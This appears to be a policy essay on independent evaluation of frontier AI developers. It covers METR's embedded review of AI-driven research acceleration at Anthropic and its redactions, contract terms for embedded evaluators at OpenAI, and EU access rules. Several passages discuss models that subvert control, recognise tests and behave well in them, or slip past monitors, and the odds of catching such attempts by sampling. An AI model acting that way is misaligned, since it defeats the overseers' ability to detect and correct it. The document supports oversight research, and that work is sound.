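*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a broader view of the consequences of published findings for developers. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, and three colleagues at the center collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a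 credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

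The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or didn't credit the evaluator, would count as not responding. This matters especially for evaluators who depend on access, since they can report a problem to the developer's staff before release and may never learn what the company did about it. The figure also covers outsiders who didn't need the developer's consent, so it doesn't show whether developers respond better to evaluators they invited.

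The Belfer study includes only published findings, so it can't detect suppression. But it does suggest that developers have had little to fear from publication. If most findings lead to no documented change and almost none to binding action, a developer gives up very little by letting an evaluator publish criticism and has little motive to suppress it. The criticism is therefore only modest evidence of the evaluator's independence. Developers' motive to suppress findings could grow if governments start to act on them. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance. If a report could stop a product from going on sale, developers would have much more reason to interfere with it, so their tolerance today may not predict their behaviour under stricter rules.

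### Records that could settle the question

A public register of assessments would show how many are never published. Before starting work, the evaluator would record which developer it was assessing, what questions it planned to investigate, what access it expected, what rights the developer had over the text, and when the report was due to be published. An entry could leave out the name of an unreleased model. After the due date, anyone could check whether the report had appeared. Evaluators would also need to record requests for access that developers refused, since the register would otherwise omit assessments that never started. If an assessment stopped early, they would need to record who ended it.

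Developers might refuse to take part if evaluators promised to name anyone who left. The option to leave silently may have helped METR recruit four competing companies for a process that none of them had tried before. METR could instead have published only how many companies started and how many finished. With so few frontier developers, people might guess who had left, but readers would at least know from the numbers whether the published results came from everyone who took part.

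A register wouldn't show whether reports had been softened. To make that visible, an evaluator could deposit its findings with someone independent of both sides before the developer read them. That person could later publish how many conclusions had been changed and how many had been removed, without revealing trade secrets. Readers can already compare METR's two versions of the May review, but this shows only the changes made after 27 April. A deposit on 25 March, before METR sent its first list of disagreements, would have covered the whole exchange.

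An evaluator can also censor itself before it writes anything down. Comparing the registered questions with those in the published report would reveal some of this self-censorship, and giving two evaluators the same records would reveal more. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation organisations and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. If an evaluator that hoped to return drew very different conclusions from the same evidence than one that would never return, readers would have reason to suspect that the hope of returning had influenced the findings. They would need to see this repeatedly, because competent evaluators also disagree for honest reasons.

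If 60 registered assessments in a row were published as planned, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% go unpublished. At METR's recent pace of about five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports a year, it would take 12 years to reach 60 with one evaluator and one company. A useful register would therefore have to combine results from many evaluators and developers.

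## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic: findings and redactions

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR asked how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If a company's models help to build their successors, the company may improve its models faster than outsiders can assess them. The question is mostly about the company, so evaluators can't answer it by testing a finished model.

### What METR did and found

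METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment but received free model usage, most of which went to analysing data. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.

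Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or get the chance to. METR therefore had a great deal of outside-the-box access but did not have even black-box access to the unreleased models.

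To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR included unreleased models and dated each by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

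That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The result also depends on the earlier rate. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was nearer 13.6 points, the same recent gains would be only 1.4 times normal. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to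 Anthropic.

After weighing all its evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far those gains extend to open-ended work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed substantially in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts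 of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### The July models and Anthropic's public statement

Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

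METR also read a private version of the report for the companion review. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

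The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it obscured how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR could see this only because it had both the public and private wording. Anthropic had the right to redact the private wording from METR's review but evidently didn't, so it wasn't redacting everything that might embarrass it.

The line matters because it is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the policy's test for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR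 but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR's main estimate can't establish that, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared it with the average over about nineteen months. If those months were slow for Anthropic, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. METR concluded only that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

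### What the redactions hid

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR had seen but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more ability from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some redactions were difficult even to describe clearly without revealing what they hid.

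| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before | The estimate, its interval and the results under other assumptions | The scores of models that nobody outside can test |
| Faster growth in computing power isn't the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | Anthropic's computing figures |
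| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Staff comments and informal polls | The main reasons for the figure |
| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

The redactions weakened the published evidence on cause more than the evidence on speed, though Anthropic's threshold depends on both. METR's published benchmark estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and its final judgment, which drew on everything it saw, still ranged from 1.3 to 3. The private evidence may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real, but it didn't give readers a much more precise figure. Readers have little evidence on the cause besides the 80% guess, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

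Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa. This is easy to believe of the bottlenecks, since knowing what was slowing Anthropic down would help a rival decide where to spend its own effort. It is less obvious why a rough breakdown of AI's contribution to each stage of training, which METR did not publish, would help as much. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

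Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also narrowed its scope by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so no finding was suppressed, but the public still doesn't know how Anthropic divided it. METR disclosed the dropped check, but readers of many other evaluations would have no way to find out about a change like this.

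### What public data could have shown

An outsider could have come close to the headline figure. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had already given an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. But the internal models contributed more than that increase. The public models alone were also consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Adding the internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

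Outsiders can use statistics to look for such a change. Epoch AI compares several descriptions of progress over time, including a straight line, a line whose slope changes at some date and various curves, to see which fits best. But each company releases few models, and each model's score is uncertain. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and the updated version scored 134.3 that October. The range around the second score was about 129.9 to 138.7, so an outsider could not be sure from these scores alone that the model had improved. Trends over many models are more reliable, but it takes time to tell a new trend from a single release that scored well by chance.

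The cause is much harder to establish from outside. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis of Mythos Preview, could not rule out extra computing power as the explanation for the model's jump in ability, because there were no reliable estimates of how much Anthropic had used. METR, however, could examine Anthropic's records. This is probably the assessment's best example of a question that METR answered with deep access and couldn't have answered from public data, though readers still can't check the answer.

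Other published numbers can also be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But total growth would speed up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, which made Anthropic a rising share of the total. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the daily code output of the company's engineers had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

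Readers can at least check whether METR's published figures are consistent with one another. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The estimate is far more than a doubling, but Cotra explains how both could be true.

Capabilities depend on training compute and better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth from compute and m the yearly growth from algorithms, so that total growth is m + c on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, growth from algorithms must rise from m to 2(m + c) − c = 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. When c is between m/2 and m, algorithms must contribute 2.5 to 3 times as much, the range Cotra considers reasonable. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and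 AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. To discover algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

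The match with the polls is weak evidence. If discovery instead depended on labour to the power of two-thirds, researchers would need to work only about 3 to 5 times as fast, before the final adjustment. The calculation shows that the staff's estimate could be compatible with METR's, but it doesn't show that either is correct.

### Relying on METR's judgment

There are good reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result probably didn't come from wanting to confirm an existing belief. METR also reported that its team wasn't unanimous. It disclosed that one member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

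METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions here. It had less control over the text of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), because Anthropic could edit METR's first draft. That evaluation also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Even honest, expert evaluators have to use judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another competent team might have attributed half of the acceleration to AI from the same records, and readers would have no way to decide between the two conclusions.

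McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is only modest support for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and had called for a slowdown, so METR's main conclusion agreed with a case the company was already making. The assessment doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been as willing to let METR publish a conclusion that undermined it.

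*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, but people acted on METR's judgment anyway. Within a week of the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Before the assessment, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

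In their forecast, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's 80% guess with the estimated doubling and concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the same calculation would give about 1.4.

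## Whether contract terms can protect an embedded evaluator's independence

METR's terms with Anthropic allowed it to tell readers that the company had redacted most of its best evidence. A year earlier, an evaluator working with OpenAI might not have had that right. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. The assessors had to keep even the terms of the agreement confidential, and they needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work.

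### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, without waiting for its rivals.

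According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding evaluators.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Amodei's promise, because a company could keep it by hiring a firm to test a finished model. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its pilots as meeting its Accord commitments and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's promise.

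Gyges rejected the comparison with banking because a bank can't expel its supervisors, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff for the job and was too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. A contract can't do much about friendships, but it can limit a developer's power to silence or punish an evaluator.

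### The evaluators' conditions

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with staff of Transluce and METR, which later became embedded evaluators. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the developers, and they take no payment that depends on their findings.
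2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Developers get a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
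4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with employees. The only exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories cited the Forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions, as one way to turn such demands into common terms. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators all describe their terms against the same standard, readers can compare agreements and notice what is missing. But an evaluator can adopt AEF-1 and still accept weak terms. For example, companies could withdraw silently from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which the letter lists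 among the early uses of the standard. The signatories acknowledged that making embedded evaluators effective would take "far more work".

### The agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, and kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. That comes close to the letter's fifth condition.

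OpenAI's four pilots, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. In the table, a dash means no information.

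| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Interpretability researchers |
| Systems and models | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests and transcripts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Model internals |
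| Contact with employees | — | Freely only with staff whom OpenAI has pre-approved | — | — | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Payment | None, but free model usage | Apollo generally charges a market rate | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None | — |
| Who approves staff | — | — | OpenAI | — | — |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto conclusions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | — | — |
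| What may never be published | — | Claims from staff conversations that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Results about internal-only models | — | — |
| Appeal | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its report, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. This is broader than the open letter would allow, since its signatories wanted developers to protect only critical interests. Anthropic had an equally broad right to request redactions from METR's two November reports. Apollo has better terms, because OpenAI can't object to a finding merely for being unfavourable. But a developer that wanted to remove an embarrassing passage would probably say it was confidential, and would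 often be right.

The payment terms differ because the evaluators have different policies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses fees that depend on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off the evaluation of that developer. A fixed fee meets the letter's condition on payment, though a customer who dislikes a report can still decline to buy another. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and is building a tool to monitor AI agents. If it sold that tool to a developer it was evaluating, the sale could conflict with the letter's condition on other business.

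The protocols OpenAI set out for all four pilots also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving straight from one side of a relationship to the other.

### Telling readers what is missing

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" an essential part of the pilot. Apollo uses the term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including how redactions affected its conclusions and how far readers can still assess those conclusions. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

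This right helps readers distinguish an evaluator that looked and found nothing from one that couldn't look. It also gives the developer more reason to grant access. If OpenAI declined to show Transluce the results of a particular test, Transluce could say so, and journalists or lawmakers could ask OpenAI why.

A notice about redactions helps less if developers often redact for ordinary reasons. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 11.5% of the embedded evaluator's 904 clean reports hid a problem, including 64 that had lost a finding. Suppose those 64 now carry a notice that important evidence is missing, and a quarter of the other 840 carry the same notice because the developer removed trade secrets unrelated to any problem. About 27% of the reports with a notice would then hide a problem, compared with about 5% of those without one.

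But if nine in ten of the other 840 reports carried the notice, only about 12% of the reports with one would hide a problem. That is barely above the average for all 904, so readers would learn almost nothing from the notice. Readers also need a description of the missing evidence, such as METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

Even a good description leaves the evidence itself hidden, and the right doesn't cover requests an evaluator never makes. A team that expects a refusal may not ask, which would make its list of declined requests misleadingly short.

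An evaluator may also hesitate to use the right fully, because a contract that lets it complain doesn't protect it from losing the next one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. The six weeks end around the middle of January, so Transluce may be writing about what OpenAI refused while it negotiates for more access. Transluce has disclosed the planned follow-up, and nothing suggests that it will hold back.

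### An unredacted copy for the board

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the dispute with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to executives and the committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

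These terms could help when managers dismiss a problem, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did with staff warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who found such a weakness could describe it in a report that executives can't edit before the committee reads it. The committee could also compare the public and private versions and judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

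The private copy also creates a record. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could ask what the committee had known and when, which gives its members a reason to read the report carefully.

The public gains much less, because the copy may lead the developer to fix more problems but doesn't raise r, the chance that a finding reaches the public. Transluce's published terms don't mention any duty for the committee to act on the findings, answer them or tell anyone else. The committee is also part of OpenAI's governance, so an outsider can't treat its silence as an independent judgment of the findings.

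### Internal models and staff conversations

The committee's copy matters most for findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can publish findings only about released ones.

Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught nine in ten cases of deception by a released model but only three in ten by the internal model. Its public report could include only the result for the released model. Transluce could add that its agreement barred it from publishing results about internal models, but readers couldn't infer the failure from that statement, because the report would need it even if the tests had worked perfectly on both models.

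OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts similarly made results from a model confidential if OpenAI had not released that model by the proposed publication date. An evaluator could wait for the release before publishing, but OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Embedding is supposed to help most with models like that, yet under this restriction their results would stay confidential indefinitely.

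OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because results could reveal what an unreleased model can do. But Transluce is mainly assessing OpenAI's tests, and it could probably describe a gap in those tests without revealing much about the model. Apollo's pilot also covers unreleased models. If OpenAI lets Apollo publish findings about them, the blanket rule for Transluce will be harder to justify.

Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

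There is a sensible case for this rule. An employee may misremember, repeat a rumour or know only part of the story, and others can hold the company to a formal statement. The rule also lets staff speak more loosely, because a careless remark won't appear in a report unless someone has confirmed it.

Attestation by the company works badly when the company is the subject of the complaint. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, and nobody took notes. Apollo can't verify this independently, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to Apollo's conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn about the warning. Asking for the attestation might also expose the engineer, since OpenAI could probably guess who had talked if few people were at the meeting.

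Apollo's terms also limit whom it can talk to. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the three dismissals in October, an employee with a serious worry may not want the company to know about the conversation, so this term could discourage the people Apollo most needs to hear from.

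### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. She said such interviews "help you find your blind spots." None of the organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

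Mowshowitz was pleased that the pilots were happening and that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners and valuable questions. But he thought the pilots clearly didn't meet Altman's commitment and looked like a retreat from it. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who are not on the pre-approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

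Ahmad may well be right about the depth of access. Raw chains of thought, training checkpoints and monitoring records are what advocates of deeper access have asked for, and few outsiders have seen them. But an employee can also follow a chance remark to a document nobody had thought to mention, and an assessor limited to approved contacts and a fixed scope mostly can't. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right about the promise, even if OpenAI's program turns out to be useful.

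OpenAI's point about standards is only partly fair. No standard binds the industry, but the open letter had appeared two months earlier. On 21 September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce's escalation route fits that advice. Pilots of six weeks and four months aren't continuous, though either could lead to something longer.

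### Evaluation or service

Goodfire's pilot is the hardest to call an evaluation. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, the pilot's main aims are to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

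Judged by what would count as success, Goodfire's work is mainly a service, though it may do more for safety than some evaluations. If Goodfire helped OpenAI fix a dangerous flaw and the public never heard about it, OpenAI would still have received what it wanted from a service. An independent evaluation with the same result would have failed at half of its purpose, because it is also meant to inform the public.

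The two companies' commercial history is another reason for caution. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be worth more without a sale. That refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire might still sell itself or its software to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to please OpenAI that METR doesn't have. It is therefore safer to count three outside evaluators at OpenAI rather than four, and to treat Goodfire's publications more like research by a supplier.

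### Testing specific safety claims

A contract can guarantee access and publication but leave the evaluator's task vague. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo adapted many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warns that embedding may accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

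Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer should be able to make four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect any reasoning behind it.

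Apollo published these claims on 1 October, and six weeks later OpenAI adopted a similar set for the pilot. This is good evidence that developers don't always choose the questions. Fixed claims also make it harder to drop an awkward question quietly, because readers can check that the final reports cover all four. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

However, the wording became weaker in two places. Apollo wanted developers to claim that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the claim in the pilot is that it would be "detectable". A plan that a model writes out in plain English is detectable, but it could still succeed if no monitor reads it. Apollo's original wording also refers to the tendency towards subversion itself, while OpenAI's second claim is that strong tests don't bring out subversion. That could be true of a model that recognises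 tests and behaves well in them.

A single confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but an evaluator can't prove it without examining every record. The chance of finding an attempt depends on how many records the evaluator examines. Suppose models had attempted subversion 20 times in ten million internal sessions. If Apollo examined a random tenth of them and recognised every attempt it saw, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a random hundredth, the chance would be about 18%. If OpenAI chose the sessions, as it did for METR's first two visits after the Hugging Face attack, neither figure would apply.

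Cotra doubts that verifying claims should come first. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much evidence as they can. Companies could then copy their competitors' effective safety methods, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a developer can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

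Apollo's four claims answer part of her objection because they are much more precise than a general statement that a model is safe. But they cover only subversion, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. An evaluator who checked all four could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to write a claim about.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is closer to what Cotra wants. METR will set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but it is limited to one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

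## Whether law or technical means can replace the developer's consent

Every embedded evaluator at OpenAI and Anthropic works there because the company agreed, and the company can let the agreement lapse. A law could require developers to grant access. Legal protection for unaffiliated researchers would make the developer's consent matter less, and better technology could remove some of a developer's reasons for refusing.

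### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory access. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose, but doesn't insist that outsiders do the evaluating. That duty comes from the Code of Practice, which a developer may sign as one way of complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

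The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outsiders must evaluate a model for large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, in addition to the company's own tests. The company must give them adequate access, which Appendix 3.4 describes for all evaluation teams. Where appropriate, this access includes activations, gradients, token probabilities, raw chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough time and computing power, and help from engineers with bugs.

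This covers white-box access and much outside-the-box access, so it comes close to the parity that Apollo Research and AVERI asked for. But the terms "adequate" and "as appropriate" let the developer judge how much access is enough, at least until a regulator disagrees.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would add much to the risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller version of an existing product. But the developer makes the comparison, and the reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code appeared in 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. A model that underperformed on the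 benchmarks might also qualify when it shouldn't.

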